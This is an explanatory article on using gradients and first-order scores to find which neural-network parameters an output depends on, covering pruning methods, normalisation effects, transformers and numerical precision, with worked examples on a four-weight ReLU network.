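# Using gradients to find the parameters a neural network's output depends on

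## What it means for an output to depend on a parameter

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into one or more output numbers. Its calculations use other numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. Networks range from teaching examples with a few dozen parameters to large language models with billions. Parameter attribution is the attempt to find which of these parameters a given output depends on. Many methods start from the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, because one backward pass computes the whole list.

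A derivative measures how fast the output changes as one weight changes by a very small amount. An engineer who plans to shrink a network by deleting weights needs to know the effect of removing a weight entirely, which is a much larger change. The word "depends" can refer to either effect, and the two can differ.

### Layers, weights and activations

Most networks compute in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the part of the network that produces one activation is called a unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, sums the products, adds another learned number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function (Donner, Geary and colleagues, *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, 2026). A bias behaves like a weight whose incoming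 activation is always 1, so "weight" can refer to both.

A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs. At zero the function has a corner, so it has no derivative there, but *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) lists the slope as 0 by convention.

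A network that chooses among answers ends in a layer with one unit per possible answer. The raw scores from this layer are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

A loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. When the network chooses among answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. For one example with one right answer, cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. The target output, the single number whose dependence on the weights is being studied, can be a logit, a probability or a loss.

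### A network with four weights

A very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has one input x, two hidden units (units between input and output), one output f and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(a x)
h2 = ReLU(b x)
f = c h1 + d h2

The weights are a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 4. At x = 1, the first hidden unit receives 2 and returns 2, and the second receives −1 and returns 0. The network's output is therefore 3 · 2 + 4 · 0 = 6.

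The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from f and applies the chain rule back towards the input, reusing the activations from the forward pass. The chain rule gives the derivative of a chain of functions as the product of the derivatives along it.

1. In the last line of the network, f changes with c at the rate h1 = 2 and with d at the rate h2 = 0. The same line gives the rates at which f changes with the two activations: 3 for h1 and 4 for h2.
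2. Each of these rates then crosses a ReLU. The first unit is on its sloping part, so the 3 passes through unchanged. The second is on its flat part, so the 4 becomes 0.
3. Multiplying by the input x = 1 gives the derivatives for a and b, which are 3 and 0.

The gradient with respect to (a, b, c, d) is thus (3, 0, 2, 0). Raising a from 2 to 2.01 raises f from 6 to 6.03, which is three times the change in a, and raising b from −1 to −0.99 leaves f at 6.

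By the same rule, the derivative for every weight in an ordinary layer is the activation entering the weight multiplied by the rate passed back from the output. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the same weight at each position, so the derivative is the sum of these products over the positions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum. A product is zero when either factor is zero. In the example, the derivative for d is zero because no activation enters it, and the derivative for b is zero because the unit after it is switched off, even though b receives an input.

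### Nudging, replacing, and trying every value

The gradient measures local dependence, meaning how much f changes when a weight moves slightly from its current value. Engineers have long used the same quantity, called local sensitivity, for models of all kinds. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations, warns that conclusions drawn from local sensitivity may not represent the model over the full range of its parameters. Even at the current value, a slope near zero is ambiguous. For example, w² and w³ both have zero slope at w = 0, but w² increases in both directions, while w³ increases in one and decreases in the other.

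Dependence can also mean that f changes when the weight is set to a particular other value. The change is a removal if that value is zero and a replacement otherwise. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), a study of how to delete weights safely, defines a parameter's importance as the error that removing it causes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses replacement. It interpolates between the weights of two checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model, to find which weight differences account for a difference in behaviour.

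Mathematicians use a broader notion, in which a function depends on a variable if there is some setting of all the variables at which changing that variable alone changes the result (*Generalizations of Swierczkowski's lemma and the arity gap of finite functions*, 2007). For a trained network, it is more natural to hold the input fixed, keep the other weights at their trained values, and ask whether any value of the one weight would change f. The table applies this narrower version, along with nudging and removal, to the four weights at x = 1.

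| Weight | Derivative of f | f after removal | Could another value change f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| b = −1 | 0 | 6 (no change) | Yes: b = +1 gives 10 |
| c = 3 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| d = 4 | 0 | 6 (no change) | No |

Neither the gradient nor removal distinguishes b from d. But replacing b with +1 switches the second unit on and raises f to 10, whereas changing d alone leaves f at 6, because d is multiplied by zero. Under the mathematicians' definition, the output depends on d too, since with b = 1 it is 6 + d. The claim that the output at x = 1 "does not depend" on d is therefore true only as long as b is zero or negative.

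Removing a parameter by setting it to zero tests only one alternative value. In this network, the second unit is inactive at b = 0, just as it is at b = −1. Removal can also miss a weight that the gradient detects. Suppose a unit h = ReLU(w x) feeds the output h − 2 ReLU(h − 1), with x = 1 and w = 2. The output is 0 and its derivative with respect to w is −1, so a small change in w changes the output, but setting w to zero gives an output of 0 again. Conversely, a weight can have a zero derivative even though removing it would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard one-ReLU example of this failure, for inputs rather than weights.

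The effect of replacing a parameter also depends on the direction of the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about activations copied from one run of a network into another in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Suppose a result needs both of two parts. Breaking either part in a working run destroys the result, but repairing only one in a run where both are broken doesn't restore it. If either part is enough on its own, breaking one has no effect, while repairing one restores the result. The same logic applies to weights copied between two checkpoints, so copying one weight from the old checkpoint into the new one can have no effect even when the reverse copy has a large one.

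Averaging derivatives can narrow the gap between the effect of a nudge and the effect of the full range of values. Because a local derivative changes with the point where it is taken, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) averages derivatives over the whole space of possible values. For b at x = 1, with the other weights fixed, the derivative is 0 for every negative value of b and 4 for every positive one, so its average between −2 and 2 is 2. This average picks up the effect that the gradient at b = −1 misses, but it describes a range of possible networks, most of which nobody has trained.

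Whether a weight affects the output depends on the input as well as the weight's value. At x = −1, the second hidden unit is active instead of the first, so h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and f is 4. The gradient for (a, b, c, d) becomes (0, −4, 0, 1), and removing b or d now reduces f to 0. Someone who tested the network only at x = 1 could conclude that b and d were safe to delete, but the network would then return 0 for every negative input. The weights an output depends on for one input can therefore differ from those the network's behaviour depends on across many inputs.

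### The choice of target

So far the target has been f itself. Now let f be the logit for an answer A, let the logit for a rival answer B stay at 0, and take the softmax probability p of A as the target. At x = 1, p is about 0.9975. The derivative of p is the derivative of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) highlights this factor because it approaches zero as p approaches 1. Here it is about 0.0025, so the derivative with respect to a drops from 3 to 0.0074. If the target is instead the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a is about −0.0074 when A is the correct answer and about 2.99 when B is.

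In that set-up, changing the target multiplies all four derivatives by the same factor, so the ranking of the weights stays the same. The ranking can change once a weight feeds more than one logit. If B's logit is g = 3 h1 instead of 0, both logits are 6 at x = 1 and each answer has probability one half. The weight a matters more than c to the logit f, with derivatives of 3 and 2. But increasing a raises f and g at the same rate, so the probability of A has a derivative of 0 for a and 0.5 for c. The probability stays at one half whatever the value of a.

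Lerma and Lucas prove the general result in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that a change that raises all logits at the same rate leaves every probability unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) goes further and concludes that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own, because adding the same function to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. Both works consider derivatives with respect to inputs or activations, but the algebra is the same for weights.

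Researchers have not agreed on a target. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the output is near its maximum. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) supports logits instead. In its tests on networks with a planted trigger in the input, gradient-based methods gave markedly different results for the two targets and located the trigger better with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits. That seems the best default for explaining why a network gave one answer rather than another, since subtraction cancels whatever raises both logits and the softmax does not flatten the result. Its weakness, as they also point out, is that it grows just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's rises.

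The differences are large in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda replaced activations in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Their ratio for how much of the effect fell on the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 with probability as the target and 1.22 with logit difference.

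Yu and colleagues found something similar with gradients over weights. They taught a language model invented facts and tried to trace its answers back to the training documents by comparing the gradient for an answer with the gradient for each document. They compared two targets, cross-entropy and the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). For a single token, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient has an extra factor of 1 − p, which brings it close to zero when the model predicts the token with confidence. In one set-up, a simple product of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. The experiment measures how well gradients find documents rather than weights, but only the target changed between the two results.

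### The cost of testing weights one at a time

The direct way to measure how removing each weight affects an output is to set the weight to zero, run the network, restore the weight and go on to the next. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* rejects this method because it requires too much computation, with as many versions of the network to evaluate as there are parameters. For a model with a billion weights and a forward pass of ten milliseconds, this would take about 116 days for one output on one input. There are also about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights, and a pair can matter even when neither weight matters alone.

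Estimating derivatives by nudging each weight in turn takes n + 1 evaluations for n weights and introduces an error that no choice of step size removes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on optimisation, explains that small steps increase rounding error and large steps increase approximation error. The backward pass avoids the repeated evaluations because all the weights share the later part of the computation, so it computes the derivatives there only once. Its result also has no step-size error.

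Reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes a gradient using at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, and that constant does not depend on the number of parameters. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says 4 to 5 is common. Computing the gradient for a model with a billion weights therefore takes about as much computation as a handful of forward passes. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, so the network must either store them, which takes memory, or compute them again.

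A backward pass computes the gradient of only one target at a time. A language model with 100,000 possible next tokens has 100,000 logits, so computing a separate gradient for each would take 100,000 backward passes. Each gradient describes only how the target responds to very small changes in the parameters. To estimate the effect of removing or replacing a parameter without running the changed network, a method has to extrapolate from the gradient at the current weights, most simply by multiplying the derivative by the size of the change.

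## First-order scores and the cases in which they are exact

Extrapolating from a derivative means treating the output as a straight line in the weight. Let f(w) be the output as a function of one weight, with the input and all other weights fixed, and let g be the derivative at the current value w. If f has a second derivative f″, Taylor's theorem gives the output after a change of δ:

f(w + δ) = f(w) + g δ + ½ f″(ξ) δ²

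Here ξ is some value between w and w + δ. A first-order score keeps the term g δ and drops the last one. The choice of δ determines what the score estimates.

| Change | δ | Score | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | very small | g | Change in f per unit change in w |
| Removal | −w | w g | Fall in f, f(w) − f(0) |
| Replacement with w′ | w′ − w | (w′ − w) g | Rise in f, f(w′) − f(w) |

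The removal score is positive when the output would fall without the weight. It can rank weights differently from the derivative alone. A weight of 0.01 with a derivative of 10 has a removal score of 0.1, while a weight of 5 with a derivative of 1 has a removal score of 5.

All three scores are in use. In *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026) use the bare derivative, which they call functional sensitivity. They take its root mean square over many inputs to get one value per parameter, so that positive and negative derivatives do not cancel. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) call the removal score synaptic saliency and trace it to Skeletonization, a pruning method from 1989. Later pruning methods changed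 only how the sign is treated. SNIP ranks weights by the absolute value of w g, and *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* squares w g.

The replacement score suits pairs of checkpoints. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base language model with a version trained to follow instructions in *Weight Patching*. Their exact test copies one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and measures how much of a chosen internal signal this recovers. There are too many neurons to test this way, so they first screen them by summing (w′ − w) g over each neuron's weights, with the derivatives taken in the base model. Derivatives taken in the trained version would give a different estimate unless f changed linearly between the two.

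### The size of the error

When a weight changes by δ, the error of the first-order score is at most ½ δ² M, where M is the largest absolute value of f″ between the old weight and the new one. Halving the change therefore cuts the bound to a quarter or less. The estimate is reliable for small changes but can fail when a weight is removed, because setting it to zero changes it by its full size.

When several weights change at once, the dropped term also includes, for each pair of them, the product of their two changes and their mixed second derivative. These products can be large even if f is linear in each weight separately.

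The bound explains when a score should be accurate, but it rarely provides a guarantee in practice because nobody knows M for a large network. Finding M would require computing second derivatives all along the path, whereas running the changed network once gives the true value that the score estimates.

Muriithi and colleagues show that a first-order prediction can quickly become inaccurate as the parameters move. They trained a small network to tell points in a disc from points in a surrounding ring, then computed the direction in parameter space that should rotate the function it had learned. When they recomputed the direction at every step, the function rotated as predicted. When they kept the original direction, a trained network departed substantially from the prediction, while an untrained one stayed much closer to it. They moved all the parameters together, so the experiment does not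 measure the error for removing a single weight. The results do suggest that training can make the output a more curved function of the weights, and that the accuracy of a first-order prediction on a freshly initialised network is a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained one.

### Exactness within one layer of a ReLU network

If f is affine in a weight, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the weight, its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero and the first-order score is exact. The output of a feedforward ReLU network in which no weight appears twice is affine in each weight separately, as long as every unit stays on the same side of its corner while the weights change.

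1. Each ReLU then multiplies its input by a constant, 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not.
2. The output is a sum over paths. A path starts at an input or a bias and runs forward to the output, and it contributes the product of its starting value, the weights it crosses and the constants of the units it passes through.
3. A path crosses each layer once, so no product contains two weights from the same layer.
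4. With the other layers fixed, the output is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the weights in the one layer. Any change confined to that layer has an exact first-order estimate, whether it involves one weight or all of them.

Weights in different layers are multiplied together, so the output is not affine in them jointly. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It divides the space of weight settings into cells, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. Inside a cell, the loss is a constant plus terms that are linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. The boundaries between cells have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume.

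The theorem concerns the hinge loss, which is built from ReLUs. The same path argument applies to a logit but fails for a probability or a cross-entropy loss, because softmax and the logarithm are curved.

Their version also allows convolutional layers, which use the same weight at many places in an image. The score stays exact when a weight is shared within a layer, because each path still uses the weight only once, but not when it is shared across layers. For example, the network w · ReLU(w x) uses one weight twice and equals w² x when w and x are positive. At w = 3 and x = 1, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, so the removal score is 3 × 6 = 18, but removing the weight lowers the output by only 9.

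In the four-weight network of the previous section, at x = 1, the removal scores for a, b, c and d are 2 · 3 = 6, 0, 3 · 2 = 6 and 0. All four match the actual effects of removal. Since a and b are in the same layer, the sum of their scores also equals the effect of removing both, which lowers the output by 6.

The scores of a and c do not add because these weights lie on the same path. Removing both lowers the output by 6, not 12. While the first unit is active, its path contributes a c x, so the mixed second derivative for a and c at x = 1 is 1. The sum of the scores leaves out the product of this derivative and the two changes, 1 · (−2) · (−3) = 6. Including it gives a total change of −6 − 6 + 6 = −6, which is exact.

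Sun and colleagues' screening score for a neuron also sums over weights that multiply one another. Each neuron in their models multiplies the results of two sets of incoming weights and has one set of outgoing weights. If one incoming set and the outgoing set both grow by 1%, the neuron's contribution grows by 2.01%, and the first-order estimate is 2%. If both sets go to zero, the contribution falls by 100%, but the estimate is a fall of 200%. Adding scores across layers is therefore reasonable for the small differences between two related checkpoints but misleading for removing a neuron.

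Even when a change is restricted to one layer, the first-order score can be wrong if a unit switches on or off along the way. In the four-weight network, replacing b = −1 with +1 has a first-order score of 0, yet the output rises by 4 because the second unit switches on. Removing a weight can also switch a unit off. The unit ReLU(w − 1) returns 2 at w = 3 and has a removal score of 3, but removing w lowers the output by only 2 because the unit has a corner at w = 1, where it switches off. Taylor's bound doesn't apply at a corner because there is no second derivative there, but the error is still no larger than the size of the change multiplied by the largest difference in slope along the way.

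### What the scores in a layer add up to

In a ReLU network without biases, the removal scores in every layer have the same total, and that total is the output. The result follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its variables by a positive number α multiplies its value by α^k. Differentiating f(αw) = α^k f(w) with respect to α, and then setting α to 1, gives:

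w₁ g₁ + w₂ g₂ + … + wₙ gₙ = k f

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor α multiplies its output by α, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies the network's output f by α, so k = 1 and the layer's scores add up to f. Multiplying the weights of all L layers by α multiplies the output by α^L, so k = L and the scores of the whole network add up to L f. In the four-weight network, each layer's scores add up to 6 and the whole network's scores add up to 12.

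*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) proves the same identity, with L + 1 in place of L because its L counts only hidden layers. The paper also derives a matching rule for the output's second derivatives.

The rule makes the first-order estimate for removing a whole layer exact, regardless of which units are active. Without biases, shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor never changes the sign of a unit's input, so no unit switches on or off until the weights reach zero. The output therefore falls linearly from f to 0. Removing the entire network also changes the output by only f, although its scores add up to L f.

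Tanaka and colleagues prove a more detailed version. The scores of a hidden unit's incoming weights, including its bias, add up to the same total as the scores of its outgoing weights. This total is the unit's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target with respect to that activation. The rule holds for any target computed from the network's outputs, including a loss.

In a network with biases, the scores of one layer's weights add up to the output only when the scores of the biases in that layer and every later layer are included. For example, 3 ReLU(2x + 1) is 9 at x = 1. The incoming weight has a score of 6 and the bias a score of 3, which add up to 9. The outgoing weight has a score of 9 by itself, since its layer has no bias.

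If the scores are computed for the loss instead of f, a layer's total is the sum of each output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. This total is small when those derivatives are small, as they often are after training.

### Layer size and pruning

Without biases, a layer with a million weights has the same total score as a layer with a thousand, so its average score is a thousand times smaller. A pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network will therefore delete mostly from the largest layer. It may even delete the entire layer, a failure that Tanaka and colleagues call layer-collapse. The network then can't be trained, because no signal can pass through the missing layer.

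SNIP ranks parameters by the absolute values of their scores, which do not have to add up to the same total in every layer. But Tanaka and colleagues measured SNIP's scores in a 19-layer image network and found the same inverse relation between a layer's size and its average score. The relation also held for GraSP, a pruning method based on second derivatives.

The low scores in a large layer are correct, since removing one of a million weights usually changes the output little. The problem is using scores for single removals to decide whether to remove many weights at once. The scores in any complete layer sum to the whole output, so checking their total would expose this problem.

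Tanaka and colleagues' solution is SynFlow, which scores an untrained network without any data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones, and uses the sum of the outputs as the target. Every score w g is then positive or zero. SynFlow deletes weights in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores in each round, so as a layer shrinks, its remaining weights each hold a larger share of that layer's total score. Tanaka and colleagues prove that pruning by positive scores with equal layer totals avoids layer-collapse whenever that is possible, provided the scores deleted in each round add up to less than one layer's total.

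In tests on 12 combinations of image networks and datasets, SynFlow consistently beat SNIP and GraSP when fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. With milder pruning, the other two methods were sometimes better.

This success is only weak evidence that w g identifies the weights that matter for particular outputs, because SynFlow scores an untrained network without feeding it any images. Tanaka and colleagues also discuss a follow-up study in which shuffling the surviving connections within each layer made little difference to accuracy. They reply that their aim was always to avoid layer-collapse, and note that accuracy dropped immediately when the pruning order was reversed. Both results fit the view that SynFlow helps mainly by setting how many weights each layer keeps, rather than by choosing which ones.

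### Weights followed by normalisation

Normalisation produces a very different total. A normalisation step subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps activations in a steady range. Batch normalisation computes both over a batch of examples during training, while layer normalisation (LayerNorm) computes them over the activations for a single example.

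Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalisation step by the same positive number does not change the step's result, because the factor cancels. The output is therefore homogeneous of degree 0 in those weights, so their removal scores add up to zero.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this from a general rule. If a smooth transformation of the weights never changes the loss, the gradient must be perpendicular to the direction the transformation moves them. For scaling, that direction is the weight vector, so the sum of w g is zero.

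The function f = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²), which divides w₁ by the length of the vector (w₁, w₂), illustrates what the rule means for attribution. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, the length is 5 and f is 0.6. The derivatives are w₂² / 5³ = 0.128 and −w₁ w₂ / 5³ = −0.096. Multiplying each by its weight gives removal scores of 0.384 and −0.384.

| Weight removed | Score w g | Actual fall in f | Score with the length held at 5 |
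|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 3 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| w₂ = 4 | −0.384 | −0.4 | 0 |

The score for w₂ is nearly right, but the score for w₁ is 0.216 too low. This error is within Taylor's bound. The second derivative is at most 0.054 in size as w₁ goes from 3 to 0, so the error can be at most ½ · 3² · 0.054, or about 0.24.

The two weights have a joint effect even though their scores total zero. Shrinking them in proportion leaves f at 0.6 until both reach zero. There the formula becomes 0/0, and software that adds a small constant to the denominator returns 0. The whole effect of removing the weights is therefore a jump at zero, which no derivative taken before that point can reveal.

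A zero total would make SynFlow's scores useless, because they are never negative and so would all have to be zero. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by computing the scores in evaluation mode, in which batch normalisation uses a stored mean and standard deviation instead of computing new ones. This makes batch normalisation an affine map, so the exactness results for ReLU networks apply again. LayerNorm has no such mode, because it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input.

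Another remedy is to treat the normalising factor as a constant when taking derivatives. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for explaining how a prediction depends on its input, where the analogous score is activation times gradient. The paper proves that across LayerNorm, the total score is multiplied by 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is the small constant in LayerNorm's denominator. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, nearly all of the total disappears, and holding the normalising factor constant restores it.

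The last column of the table shows their remedy applied to weights. The remedy replaces the function with a simpler one that ignores any effect a weight has through the normalising factor. The scores now add up to f, and the score for w₁ is exact, but the score for w₂ is 0 even though removing w₂ raises the output from 0.6 to 1. Individual scores can therefore be wrong even when their total is correct.

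### Scores that change when the function does not

Many weight settings compute the same function as a trained network. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues use this symmetry to derive the equality of incoming and outgoing scores, which Tanaka and colleagues prove directly.

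In the four-weight network, changing a from 2 to 20 and c from 3 to 0.3 keeps f at 6. The derivative for a falls from 3 to 0.3 and the derivative for c rises from 2 to 20, which reverses their ranking by g. The removal scores both stay at 6, because a is multiplied by 10 while its derivative is divided by 10, and the reverse holds for c. For comparing weights in different layers of a ReLU network, w g is therefore better than g, since a ranking by g partly reflects how training happened to divide the scale between layers.

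The replacement score lacks this protection against rescaling. Suppose a second checkpoint has the rescaled weights a = 20 and c = 0.3 and is otherwise identical. The two checkpoints compute the same function, but the replacement scores are 18 · 3 = 54 for a and −2.7 · 2 = −5.4 for c. Both scores are exact, since copying only the new a into the old network raises the output from 6 to 60, and copying only the new c lowers it to 0.6. Copying both leaves the output at 6. Replacing one weight can therefore have a large effect because the networks' scales differ, even if they have learned the same function. The risk is smaller when one checkpoint was trained briefly from the other, because its scales have had less time to drift.

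Softmax creates another problem for the removal score. Kunin and colleagues note that adding the same number to all the weights leading from one unit to the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Take two logits u h and v h with h = 1, u = 1 and v = 0, so that the first answer has a probability of 0.731. Adding 5 to both weights keeps the probability and its derivative the same, but raises the removal score for u from 0.197 to 1.18. The actual effect of removing u also changes, from a fall of 0.231 to a fall of 0.724. A probability cannot fall by 1.18, but the more serious problem is that zero is an arbitrary reference point for these weights, so setting u to zero lowers it by 1 in the original network and by 6 in the shifted one.

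### What a derivative proves

If the derivative of f with respect to a weight is non-zero at the weight's current value, some nearby values must give a different output, because the slope would be zero if f were constant over a small interval around the current value. The output therefore depends locally on the weight, but removing the weight can still leave the output unchanged.

A nonzero derivative proves that the output depends on a parameter, but a zero derivative at one point does not rule out dependence, as the earlier examples of w² and the weights b and d showed.

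A nonzero derivative with respect to a parameter shows that a network's output depends on that parameter. The converse holds at almost every parameter setting if the output is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, as are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that the zeros of an analytic function have measure zero unless the function is zero everywhere. This applies to the derivative because the derivative of an analytic function is also analytic.

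The proof begins with zeros at which the gradient is not zero. Near such a point, the zeros form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space, and this surface has no volume. At any other zero, the derivatives cannot all be zero, or the function would be zero everywhere. The point is therefore a zero of some partial derivative whose gradient is not zero there, and the first argument applies to that derivative. There are only countably many partial derivatives, so all these surfaces together have no volume.

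For attribution, we can apply this result to the derivative of f with respect to one weight, with the input held fixed, because that derivative is also analytic. If the output depends on the weight at some setting of the parameters, the derivative is not zero everywhere. The settings where it is zero therefore have measure zero, and a setting drawn from a continuous distribution avoids them with probability one.

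A similar test works for a single weight when all the others are held at their trained values. The output is then an analytic function of that weight, so unless the function is constant, its derivative is zero only at isolated points. Taking the derivative at a random value of the weight would therefore show, with probability one, whether changing the weight could change the output. The test assumes exact arithmetic and does not measure the size of the effect.

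*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that helps extend results about random weights to trained ones. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is analytic in its parameters if its activation function is analytic. The paper shows that if such a network's starting weights come from a continuous distribution, gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 cannot collapse that distribution onto a set of measure zero. It uses this to prove that different prompts lead to different internal states. The same argument implies that training will almost surely not end at a setting where the derivative for a given weight, on a given input, is exactly zero, provided the output can depend on that weight.

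The proof of this conclusion covers gradient descent on the full data or on batches, but not the adaptive optimisers that large models generally use. It also assumes that every parameter's initial value is drawn from a continuous distribution, but networks often start with all their biases at exactly zero, including those of Tanaka and colleagues.

The argument also depends on the activation function. Nikolaou and colleagues name tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the assumption to SiLU and SwiGLU, which are also smooth, and to piecewise-analytic functions, for which the argument fails. For example, ReLU is piecewise analytic, but in the four-weight network at x = 1, the derivative with respect to b is zero for half of all possible values of b.

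Gradients in a smooth network are almost never exactly zero, but they can be far too small to detect. For example, the slope of GELU at an input of −20 is about −10⁻⁸⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer using that format rounds the slope to zero.

Software can also return a wrong derivative at a corner. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. At x = 0, standard software follows the zero-slope convention and returns a derivative of 0. Subtracting x gives a function that is always zero, but the software returns a derivative of −1 at x = 0. So a computed derivative can be non-zero even when the function does not depend on the variable.

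Lee and colleagues prove that if every layer has suitable biases, automatic differentiation software returns the true derivative wherever one exists. They also prove that the share of parameter settings with no derivative is at most the number of corners in the activation functions divided by the number of values a parameter can take. For a million ReLU units, which have one corner each, and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 0.02%. The bound counts all settings equally, so it is less reassuring for pruned networks, in which many weights are exactly zero.

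### How much exactness remains in a transformer

Transformers break several of the conditions for exactness at once. An attention head uses separate sets of weights to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position in the text. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can read, turns the results into attention weights with a softmax, and uses these to average the values. The head then multiplies the average by another set of weights and passes the result to the rest of the model.

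The head's own output is linear in each of the value and output projection weight matrices when its other weights are fixed. It is nonlinear in the query and key weights because they act through the softmax.

The curvature can be strong even in a tiny head. If one token's comparison score is a single weight w and another token's is 0, the first token receives an attention weight of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 1, the removal score for this attention weight is 0.197, and setting w to 0 actually lowers it by 0.231. At w = 4, the softmax is close to saturation, so the removal score is only 0.071, but the actual fall is 0.482.

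Ali and colleagues show that attention also changes the totals of activation times gradient. When the inputs to a head and its comparison scores are centred on zero, the total includes an extra term that depends on the covariance between the two. Their remedy is again to hold the attention weights constant. Applying this to parameters would give every query and key weight a score of zero, even though these weights determine which tokens the head attends to.

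A value weight's first-order score is no longer exact at the model's output, because the later normalisation, attention and activation functions are nonlinear. If LayerNorm comes before the last layer, only that layer's weights, which produce the logits, have exact scores for a logit. In models such as GPT-2, even those scores are inexact, because the same weights also embed the input tokens.

The total of a layer's scores also loses its simple meaning in most transformers. These models add each block's output to a running sum, and each block's input is a normalised copy of that sum. Scaling the entire sum before the final normalisation leaves the logits nearly unchanged, so the scores of all the contributions to it add up to almost zero. Scaling one block's contribution changes the balance between that block and the others, so its scores can add up to a positive or negative number, and their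 total need not equal the logit or zero.

A transformer can also contain parameters whose true derivative is zero at every setting. In an attention head whose position information is already in its input, a bias added to every key changes all the comparison scores for a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Rounding errors may still make the computed gradient slightly non-zero, so a non-zero computed derivative is proof of dependence only if it is clearly larger than the rounding error.

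Rounding also affects the comparison with actual removal. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If software stores a logit near 20 in this format, a removal that should change it by 0.01 will usually appear to change nothing, and will occasionally appear to change it by 0.125. Low precision in the weights themselves causes a different problem. If software rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values, the output is constant between rounding thresholds and jumps at each one, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, even for weights whose next allowed value would change the answer.

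## Loss gradients that vanish after training, and scores from second derivatives

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training examples. Once the loss reaches a minimum, no small change to any weight lowers it, so the derivative of the average loss is zero for every weight, important or not. The removal score w g is then also zero for every weight, so it cannot rank them.

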